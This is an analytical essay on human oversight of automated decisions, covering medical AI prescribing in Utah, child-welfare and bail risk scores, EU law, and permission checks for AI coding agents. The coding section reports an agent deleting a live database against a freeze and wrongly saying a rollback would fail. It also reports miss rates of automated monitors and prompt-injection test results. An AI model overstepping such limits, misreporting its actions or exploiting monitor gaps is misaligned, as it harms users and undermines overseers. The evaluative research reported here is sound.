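The benefits are harder to judge than the risks. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* update reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported no robust evidence of benefit, because the office had left most of those measurements for later stages. Many Utah counties lack doctors, and a missed renewal can leave someone without blood-pressure tablets. The state has accepted a risk on patients' behalf, and it cannot say what they gain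 in return until it measures how many such gaps in treatment the software prevents.

### Returning to full review

A pilot that misses a benchmark cannot advance. If a pilot like Nolla's has a critical failure or severe adverse event, the company must report it within 24 hours, and doctors must again approve every prescription. The state may also end any agreement at any time, for any reason.

This works well for harm that someone notices and connects to the prescription. Catching less obvious errors depends on which prescriptions doctors sample. If a system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, one in 200 is wrong, and doctors check a tenth of them, they have about a 41 per cent chance of seeing at least one error in a given month. The state could catch more errors by sampling blood thinners and other risky drugs more heavily, and by returning to full review after any substantial change to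 the software.

### The doctors' objections

In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that without one, patients could stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

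Alan Smith, the board's chair, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Michelle McOmber of the Utah Medical Association asked how the AI would detect that a doctor had meant a prescription only as a temporary trial, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026). The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board in June to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

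The state refused to suspend the pilot. Officials replied the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that a doctor still approved every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They added that other medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the software includes the clinical questions the board was worried about. They also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting.

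The first point is a good answer about the stage the pilot had reached, but the board's main objection applies to the later stages, when no doctor sees most renewals beforehand. The state has a better argument when the AI is compared with current practice. Doctronic notes in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and software that asks about new symptoms every time may be more thorough. Both methods might miss the ulcer in Smith's patient if it has caused no symptoms. A fair trial would compare the AI with ordinary renewals and count the missed problems in each.

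Because of the dispute, the board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals before approval. This gives the board the early say it lacked in January.

### Whose name is on the prescription

Every prescription carries the name of a licensed doctor. The company must have malpractice insurance that covers the AI or be able to pay claims itself, and injured patients can still sue. According to the state's answers, the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched".

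Under Doctronic's agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor who relies on the AI and is involved only as the named prescriber, without direct contact with the patient. This is reasonable, because it would be unfair to discipline someone over a renewal they had no chance to examine. But it also means that a doctor's name on a prescription doesn't guarantee that anyone exercised professional judgement over it. The waiver doesn't protect the doctor from a patient's lawsuit either, so in the later stages the named prescriber could still become what Elish called a moral crumple zone. The company controls the software and gains from each renewal it handles, so it should pay for the software's errors, and the doctor should answer for the reviews they carry out.

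A state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot leaves open whether the software is a medical device that needs FDA review, and whether federal law allows an AI to prescribe at all. Utah's office says its agreements do not interfere with the FDA's authority, so both questions remain for the federal government to answer.

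## Child protection and bail: officials who may overrule a score

Parents reported to the child-protection hotline in Pittsburgh cannot opt out of algorithmic scoring, whereas patients in Utah can turn down AI prescribing and ask for a doctor. Since August 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a statistical model to score reports of suspected neglect, and staff consider the score when they decide whether to investigate. The county Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still described the tool as in use at the end of October 2026.

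A mistake about whether to investigate a report can do serious harm. If staff wrongly dismiss the report, a child may stay in danger. If they investigate needlessly, an official questions the parents, relatives and teachers, and the family may fear losing the child.

### From a phone call to a default

State law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse or severe neglect. The county decides whether to investigate other reports. A call screener takes the details, looks up the household in the county's records and rates the risk before running the tool. The tool draws on hundreds of items about the household, such as earlier reports and time in jail. It scores each child from 1 to 20 and displays only the highest score. A supervisor makes the final decision, and the investigators never see the score.

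When a score is high or low enough, the software proposes a decision. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains that a score of 18 or more in a household with a child under 16 sets the default to "investigate". A score of 12 or less sets it to "do not investigate" if every child is seven or older. In both cases the screen shows a label instead of the number, and supervisors can overrule the default.

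The county and a research team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology jointly chose what the model should predict. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) explains that deaths and near-deaths were too rare to model, and that the county had no meaningful record of confirmed neglect. The team instead predicted whether, over the next two years, a child would be reported again if the county did not investigate, or placed in foster care if it did. Later versions predict only removal from home, because a new report can have causes other than serious harm.

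The county set the cut-off for the high-risk default, which it originally called a "mandatory screen-in". Its leaders cared most about deaths and near-deaths, so the team looked for a cut-off that would catch many of those cases. In past data, the chosen cut-off flagged 24 per cent of referrals and 60 of the 123 death and near-death cases. Responding to the call could not have prevented most of these cases, since the harm had often already happened, but they helped to identify families in serious trouble.

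This cut-off reflects how much risk the county would tolerate. About 22 per cent of the flagged children entered foster care within two years, compared with 2 per cent of those in the lowest group. The county accepted that most flagged children would stay at home, and that about half of the most serious cases would get no flag. It also let supervisors override a flag, provided the county documents and reviews each override.

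### Wrong scores on the screen

For more than a year after the launch, a software fault made some database queries return zero instead of a family's history, so some families got the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals and compared them with the scores staff had seen and what staff had done.

Screeners were good at finding families whose score was too low. Among cases that displayed a score from 11 to 15, they opened investigations into almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators, who had not seen the scores, then accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. This suggests that the screeners had picked out families with real problems.

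Staff did less well when the score was too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all flagged cases and 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake. Some of the wrongly flagged families may have needed a visit anyway, since the county investigated about 45 per cent of all referrals in the study. But a supervisor had to approve an exception to dismiss a flagged case, while nobody needed permission to investigate one.

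The screeners could avoid the fault's effects without noticing it. They had heard the call, could read the correct history in the records, and had rated the case before they saw the score. They had also learned the job without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people trained after its introduction would do as well. No one hired since 2016 has screened calls without it.

The staff paid some attention to the tool. After its launch, they investigated 71 per cent of the cases that deserved a flag, up from 58 per cent. The overall investigation rate hardly changed, probably because the county investigates as many cases as it has staff for. A false flag can therefore put one family through a needless investigation and may leave another without a necessary one.

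Scores in the middle of the range may matter much less. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in between. When they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to history and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision to match it. The transcripts alone don't show whether this was good judgement or a convenient excuse.

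### What staff did to the racial gap

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared staff decisions with those the tool would have made alone. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with better data that the county later supplied. The table gives the corrected shares of children whose cases led, or would have led, to an investigation.

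| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, investigating scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, investigating only mandatory flags | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

Following the tool alone would have produced a much wider gap than the staff's decisions did. Part of the 17.9 points comes from the cut-off, because investigating every child who scored 15 or more would have covered about 59 per cent of these children, while staff investigated about 47 per cent. But investigating only the mandatory flags would also have produced a wider gap than the staff's decisions, even though it would have covered far fewer children.

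The researchers also watched and interviewed 13 staff members. Screeners considered the whole situation and discounted factors they thought the tool overrated. One dismissed a ten-year-old prison record as irrelevant to the family's current situation, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). Such records are more common among Black families in the county, so ignoring old ones narrows the racial gap even if the screener isn't thinking about race.

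The better data reversed the comparison between the tool alone and staff using it. The tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate in the first analysis but 2 points less accurate in the second, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way. If cleaning the data differently can reverse the ranking, the case for or against full automation needs a stronger basis than this measure of accuracy.

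Nobody in Allegheny proposes to let the tool decide alone, so a county deciding whether to buy such a tool needs to compare decisions made by staff using it with its earlier practice. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) covers almost 80,000 referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral that involved a Black child. The tool reduced this gap by about 3 percentage points, mostly among the high-scoring cases where the default applies. The gap in removals from home also narrowed, and both missed cases and needless investigations became rarer for Black and white children.

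Two of the study's three authors helped build the tool, and they identify mistakes by whether a child later left home, which depends partly on the agency's own decisions. Still, the long run of data and the checks on earlier trends make the study better evidence of the tool's effect than the first two rows of the table. The county's 2024 summary relies on an earlier version of the study, which reported a 46 per cent reduction in the investigation gap. The published figures imply a reduction of about 30 per cent.

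### The county and its critics

The county's main argument is that staff made poor use of its records before they had the tool, investigating almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissing a quarter of the highest-risk ones. The county also stresses that people make every decision, but its summary reports that some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreement required. They did not know which data went into a score or how much each item counted.

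*The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, argues that apparently technical choices in the tool are policy decisions that the public never debated. One such choice is to classify a household by its highest score. In a hypothetical family whose children score 5, 10 and 18, the whole family counts as high-risk, even if the call concerned the child who scored 5. This rule would have labelled 33 per cent of Black households in the audit's data high-risk, compared with 20 per cent of other households. Differences in the number of children did not explain the gap.

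The county can reply that an investigator has to consider every child in the home, so a danger to one of them matters whoever the call was about. Some of the data is harder to defend. The auditors rebuilt the model without juvenile probation records, which are much more common in Black households. The rebuilt model had a 0.737 probability of ranking a child who was later removed from home above one who was not, compared with 0.739 for the original. The county could therefore drop these records and still rank children almost as well.

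The audit also criticizes the tool for using facts that a family can never change, such as whether a parent was ever in the county jail, and for offering no way to contest a score. Evidence that the tool narrowed the racial gap does not resolve these objections. Some versions also use records of mental-health treatment, which raises a similar problem for people with disabilities. The US Justice Department had been examining whether the tool discriminates against families with disabilities, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023).

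### Kentucky's judges

Allegheny's supervisors work for the agency that sets the default and can review their overrides. Judges are independent, so a legislature that gives them a risk score has less control over how they use it.

In the United States, a judge usually decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant may go home until trial, and may demand money to guarantee the defendant's return. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a score for the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime. Release without payment became the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, but judges could depart from this default if they gave a reason.

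Megan Stevenson studied more than a million Kentucky cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The legislature had hoped to release more people safely. The law changed how judges set bail, but releases rose only slightly. Judges used their discretion to return gradually to their old habits, which removed much of the law's effect. Missed court dates and crime before trial rose along with releases.

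Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that the racial gap in bail decisions widened after the law, for two reasons. Judges in counties with larger white populations followed the new default more often. Judges also overrode it more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in detention after adjusting for different regional trends, but that adjustment also removes much of the first cause. Under either analysis, a Black defendant in a county where judges ignored the default still missed its benefit.

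Cheng and colleagues point out that they found the opposite, since Allegheny's staff reduced the tool's racial gap. Overruling a score can evidently correct a bias or introduce one, depending on who overrules it and what they know about the case that the score leaves out.

### Defendants who never went home

To evaluate a judge's overrides, researchers have to know what would have happened without them. They can check whether a defendant released against the algorithm's advice came back to court, but they cannot observe how a defendant detained against its advice would have behaved if released. Leaving out the detained defendants would bias the comparison, because judges detain people they consider dangerous.

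*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, compares the results of an algorithm's bail decisions with those of strict judges. It starts with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, because their behaviour was on record. The algorithm then chooses which of these defendants to detain until its detention rate matches that of the strict judges. The method works if the courts assign cases more or less at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

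Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang used such differences to evaluate overrides in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). They extrapolated from real judges to an imaginary one who releases everyone. Suppose three judges release 60, 80 and 90 per cent of similar defendants, and 15, 18 and 19.5 per cent of those released miss court or commit a new offence. These points lie on a straight line, which reaches 21 per cent when everyone is released.

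This gives an estimate of how often the jailed defendants would have misbehaved if released. Of every 100 defendants, the judge who releases 80 per cent lets 80 go, and 18 per cent of those, or 14.4, misbehave. If all 100 had been released, 21 would have misbehaved, so the other 6.6 must be among the 20 whom the judge detained, which gives those 20 a misconduct rate of 33 per cent. This judge is doing better than chance, because 20 defendants picked at random would have had a rate of 21 per cent. But if the 20 with the worst scores would have had a rate of 40 per cent, the judge is doing worse than the algorithm.

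Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 per cent of the judges in their study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 per cent were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They seemed to rely more on relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking events.

The estimate for detained defendants depends on the shape of the line beyond the most lenient judge. If that judge releases 90 per cent of defendants, extending the line to 100 is fairly safe, but it is much less so if the judge releases 60. The comparison also assumes that judges are trying to prevent the same misconduct that the algorithm predicts. A judge who releases a single mother with a bad score so that her children can stay at home may know the risk and accept it. If the mother then misses court, the study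 would count the release as a poor override.

Even with these doubts, the differences between judges matter more than the average. A ban on overrides would have improved most judges' decisions, but it would also have prevented the few who improved on the score from doing so. A court could instead show judges the results of their overrides, to help them learn which of their reasons predict outcomes. Child-protection staff need this feedback too. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that before the tool was introduced, Allegheny's screeners did not learn what happened to the families they had assessed, so they had little chance to improve.

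### Whether oversight makes a bad tool respectable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green used such evidence to argue that people mostly cannot supervise algorithms in the ways policies require of officials, because they follow bad advice, reject good advice and add biases of their own. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, some forbid decisions made without a person, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

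Green concluded that the policies do harm because they let an agency adopt a flawed or controversial tool and answer every objection by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that official may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the leaders who bought the tool. Green proposed that the agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review the plan and approve or reject it.

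The usual reply is that staff have information which the score lacks. A hotline caller may describe what a child said that morning, which no database contains. Allegheny's wrongly low scores are good evidence for this, since staff found many of the families that the tool had underrated. A randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, also supports it. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, found that access to a similar tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that in the same trial, access to the tool reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries, perhaps because the score let staff concentrate on the details of the allegation.

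This reply shows that people can sometimes oversee an algorithm, but it does not refute Green's case for requiring evidence. Officials' judgment helped in Allegheny, where they had the details of the call, the records and experience of working without a score. Most of the judges in the study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang also had discretion, but they made decisions worse. An agency that promises oversight should therefore have to show whether its own staff are more like the Allegheny officials or these judges.

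But it would be wrong to demand that proof only from agencies that adopt a tool. Allegheny's unaided screeners were inconsistent, and no one had asked the county to prove that they worked well. A small trial with a fixed end date could provide evidence about both arrangements before the county commits to one. Staff could also judge old cases with deliberately altered scores, which would test them as the software fault did, but without putting any child at risk.

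### When European law counts a score as the decision

In the European Union, people's legal rights can depend on whether a human takes part in a decision about them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Safeguards must still apply, and where the exception rests on a contract or consent, they include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police and criminal courts.

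European data-protection authorities had already said in their guidance that an agency could not avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by employing somebody to click "approve". The guidance requires a person with the authority and competence to change the decision. It was less clear how the rule applied when one organisation calculated a score and another made the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice answered that question on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked for details, SCHUFA gave only a general account of its methods because it regarded the rest as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

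The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, applicants would be left without an explanation, because the bank that made the decision could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, was not responsible for the decision. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court considered who had real authority, rather than stopping at the bank's formal authority.

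The judgment sets no percentage for "strongly". According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. Allegheny's staff investigated only 66 per cent of flagged cases. EU law does not apply to them, but a European agency with similar figures could argue that its staff do not draw strongly on the score. The rate of agreement alone, however, is a poor measure of how much officials depend on a score. They may agree with an excellent score 98 per cent of the time after examining every case, or disagree a third of the time because they are guessing. Their decisions when the score is wrong are better evidence.

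Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the judgment to a public service. The state employment agency wanted software to sort jobseekers by their chances of finding work, which would affect the help they received. The agency maintained that its advisers would make the final decision, but the court ruled that the calculation could itself be the decision if advisers relied on it heavily. A lower court had to look again at how advisers would use the calculation.

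An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the credit agency claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

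The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how different data would have changed the result. Some of Allegheny's screeners had tried to work this out for themselves by rerunning the tool with slightly altered details.

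## Coding agents: permission prompts, automated checks and administrators' rules

A programmer working with an AI coding agent may have to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, most of them about whether to let the agent run a single command. Nearly all of these commands are harmless, but one could delete a company's data.

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out actions on a computer. The programmer asks for a result, such as a repaired login page, and the model proposes a step. The step might be to read or change a file, run a test, install software, fetch a web page or send finished code to colleagues. The program runs the step and returns the outcome to the model, which proposes the next one. The agent usually has the same access as the person who started it, so if she can reach the company's live database from her computer, the agent may be able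 to reach it too.

### A freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, an online service whose agent builds software from plain-language requests. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted a live database containing records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent also wrote that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data.

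Most of this account comes from Lemkin's posts, though Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion and said it "should never be possible". The agent attributed the mistake to panic in its messages. That is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can generate a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

The freeze failed because it existed only as an instruction to the model, while the agent still had working access to the live database. Knight Capital's $2 million limit had a similar weakness, since no control enforced it. After the incident, Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode. The separation is an enforced bound, because an agent with no connection to the live database cannot delete it, however it interprets its instructions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing*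 (2026) cites a report of a later case, in which an agent in another tool, Cursor, deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS in 2026.

### Four layers in Claude Code

According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, written instructions influence what the model tries to do, but the surrounding program enforces the permission rules. Four parties or settings determine what the program allows.

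Anthropic builds some limits into the program. For example, it will not automatically approve a command it recognises as deleting critical folders, even if the user has given standing permission. Under most of these limits, the action can still go ahead if a person allows it. In the least restrictive mode, a user can even turn off the prompt about critical folders.

An organisation's administrator can install managed settings that users cannot override, except for a few related to security. Users can write their own rules to allow an action, deny it or make the program ask first. The session's permission mode determines what happens in most cases the rules don't cover. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes.

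| Mode | What runs without a question to the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the project, and a few other low-risk actions |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands that an automated check approves |
| Auto | Everything that the automated check lets through |
| Don't ask | Reading and actions approved in advance; the program refuses the rest |
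| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

Suppose the agent proposes `git push origin main`, which sends its work to the copy of the code that the whole team shares. The programmer has a rule that allows all such commands, but her administrator has a rule that requires the program to ask her first. The program checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. No deny rule matches here, so the program follows the administrator's rule and asks the programmer, even in auto or bypass mode.

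If the administrator had denied the command, the program would refuse it in every mode, whatever the programmer's settings. Without the administrator's rule, her allow rule would let the command run before the automated check reviewed it. If no rule covered the command, the outcome would depend on the mode. The program would ask her in manual mode, consult the check in auto mode, refuse the command in don't-ask mode and run it in bypass mode.

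A restriction from any level therefore overrides a permission from any other. When the programmer downloads a project from a stranger, restrictions in its files apply at once, but permissions apply only after she has accepted the project as trusted. The project's files also cannot switch her session into auto or bypass mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). An add-on she installs can sometimes approve an action that her own deny rule forbids, but if the organisation has managed settings, the deny rule holds by default.

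These rules match the wording of a command, which does not always show what the command will do. Anthropic therefore advises users to combine them with a sandbox, in which the operating system blocks access to files and networks outside set limits.

From 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans started in auto mode, and a later version made it the built-in default on every plan. Users who keep that default accept Anthropic's judgement of how many harmful commands auto mode's check may miss. An administrator can choose a different default or turn auto mode off.

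### Codex and its sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on the sandbox. OpenAI describes two settings. One limits the agent to reading, lets it edit within the project, or gives it full access. The other determines whether it asks for approval before any command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never. The user can answer these requests or leave most of them to a second agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox keeps the same limits whoever answers.

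*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how automated review reduces interruptions, using 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

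Administrators can give Codex requirements, which users cannot override, or defaults, which users can change during a session. A command rule in the requirements can forbid an action or make Codex ask first, but cannot allow one. If several rules match, the strictest applies. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, if Codex has no valid saved copy of the requirements from OpenAI's service and cannot download them, it continues without them. Codex then works within looser bounds, whereas an insulin pump that loses its sensor moves to a more cautious dose. An organisation that cannot accept this can also install requirements directly on its computers.

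Both products return control to a person after the reviewer repeatedly refuses actions. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts its work after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. These are simple versions of the take-back rule that Yan and colleagues studied, but they count only refusals, so a series of harmful actions that the reviewer wrongly approves would not trigger them.

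### Anthropic's case for an automated check

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company infers that many people approve prompts by reflex. This is plausible, but the percentages don't establish it. If 97 per cent of the commands are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 97 per cent. Trębacz and colleagues treat the approval rate of about 99 per cent by Codex's reviewing agent as a sign that the agent doesn't obstruct work. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design rather than because they think the plan is dangerous.

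In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on code in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6 per cent), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the check let through. Together, they would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone, and missed 110. Adding these testers to the check would therefore have achieved very little.

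Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can explain only part of the problem, because even fresh testers approved about five dangerous commands in six. Suppose reading a prompt takes ten seconds of a programmer's time, worth 20 cents, and a dangerous command costs 10,000 dollars. By the review formula, an early prompt is worth its cost if more than about one command in 8,500 is dangerous. After 50 prompts, more than about one in 2,500 must be dangerous.

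There are good reasons to doubt the exact figures. Anthropic was studying its own product. The testers had little to lose because the code was not theirs, and they might have looked harder at commands that could destroy their own work. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual, although they did not know what the study measured. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment, and a check can catch more dangerous commands simply by blocking more commands overall. Even so, the testers' catch rate would have to rise more than sixfold to match the check's.

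Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

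The comparison covers only flagged sessions, and it could reverse across all sessions. If there were 10,000 manual and 10,000 automatic sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the automatic ones, then at Anthropic's rates about six manual sessions and seven automatic ones would contain serious harm. Users also chose their own modes. Anthropic recommends manual mode for sensitive work, where a mistake tends to do more damage, and that alone could raise the manual figure. But auto mode lets tasks run longer without a pause, so its sessions may include more actions, which would bias the comparison against auto mode.

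The case for the automated check is stronger because many people skip permission prompts or approve commands so broadly that, without it, their agents' actions would often go unchecked. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing permissions for shell commands, many of them broad enough to allow almost anything. OpenAI similarly found that a sizeable minority of its own staff had allowed every command that begins with "python".

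Anthropic also brought in two outside organisations. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode. Against Codex with auto-review, 5.83 per cent succeeded, though OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer soon afterwards. If repeated runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the effective sample is closer to 72 than to 720, and the true success rate against Claude could still be about 4 per cent.

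Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But he points out that the check missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation. He would rather find ways to keep harmful tools and sensitive data out of the agent's reach.

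### What independent tests found

The first independent test came out in April 2026 and was much less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 tasks on running software systems, such as restarting services or cleaning up old files. Each task has definite limits on what the agent may change, but the requests deliberately leave some of them unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of the actions that went beyond those limits (95 per cent confidence interval 73.8 to 87.4). Among the actions that the automated check evaluated, it missed 70.3 per cent of those outside the limits and blocked 31.9 per cent of those inside them.

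Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17 per cent on real traffic. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between that result and theirs to the kind of work they tested, and do not treat the two as contradictory. They also tested auto mode when it was very new. It had launched as a research preview on 24 March, eleven days before their paper appeared, and became generally available on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Since then, Anthropic has given the check more information about the files and destinations that a command affects and added rules on confidential data.

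In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks in November on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a similar product from China. They then resubmitted the recorded actions to each product's check, first with the original request and then with a sentence stating the permitted scope.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
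|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions missed during the tasks | 13 of 24 (54%) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |
| Missed on a second check, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Missed on a second check, scope stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Tasks that ended with out-of-scope changes | 13 of 128 | 54 of 128 | 24 of 128 |

These results don't establish that Claude Code's check has improved. With 24 actions, the 95 per cent interval around 54 per cent runs from about 35 to 72 per cent, which includes the earlier figure of 70.3. When Yang and colleagues repeated the check on the same 24 actions, it missed ten one time and 16 another. The last row may matter more to the user than the miss rate, because Codex's agent proposed far more out-of-scope actions than Claude Code's, so Codex's check had many more chances to fail.

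Most of the misses happened because the check had no stated rule to apply. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that did not appear in the request or in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old experimental files for a range of tickets but did not say whose files it could remove. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the check approved the deletion. When the request limited the task to the user's own files, the check blocked the same action.

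This counts as a miss even though the check had not been given the rule, because the colleague loses the files either way. Using a stronger model for the check did not consistently reduce misses. A programmer reading the prompt, however, might have recognised whose files they were. People can contribute this kind of knowledge, as Allegheny's screeners did, though the results from the 1,053 testers show that they often fail to apply it. Writing the limit down is more reliable. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, none of the 384 runs included an out-of-scope proposal. But Yang and colleagues took the statements of scope from the benchmark's answers, so they were complete and correct, and few users will describe their limits so well.

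Miss rates for Claude Code's check in 2026 ranged from 7 to about 70 per cent, depending on the test. The low rates came from tests of attacks and plainly dangerous commands, and the high ones from tests of ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target. To prevent mistakes of the second kind, an organisation should work on specifying the bounds before it looks for a better check.

### Plans and irreversible steps

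The testers' poor results support Mitchell and colleagues' broader argument that "oversight degrades the overseer". A programmer supervising an agent has to pursue her own goal, judge each request and anticipate side effects at the same time. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, she also loses touch with work she no longer does herself, which makes the next request harder to judge.

Mitchell and colleagues also raise the risk of a feedback loop, though they do not measure it. If developers treat users' approvals as signs of success when they train the next model, hasty approvals could favour agents whose plans are easy to skim.

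Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts on the person's authority. Anthropic's figures also cast doubt on the objection, since they show that many users have adapted by turning off the permission prompts.

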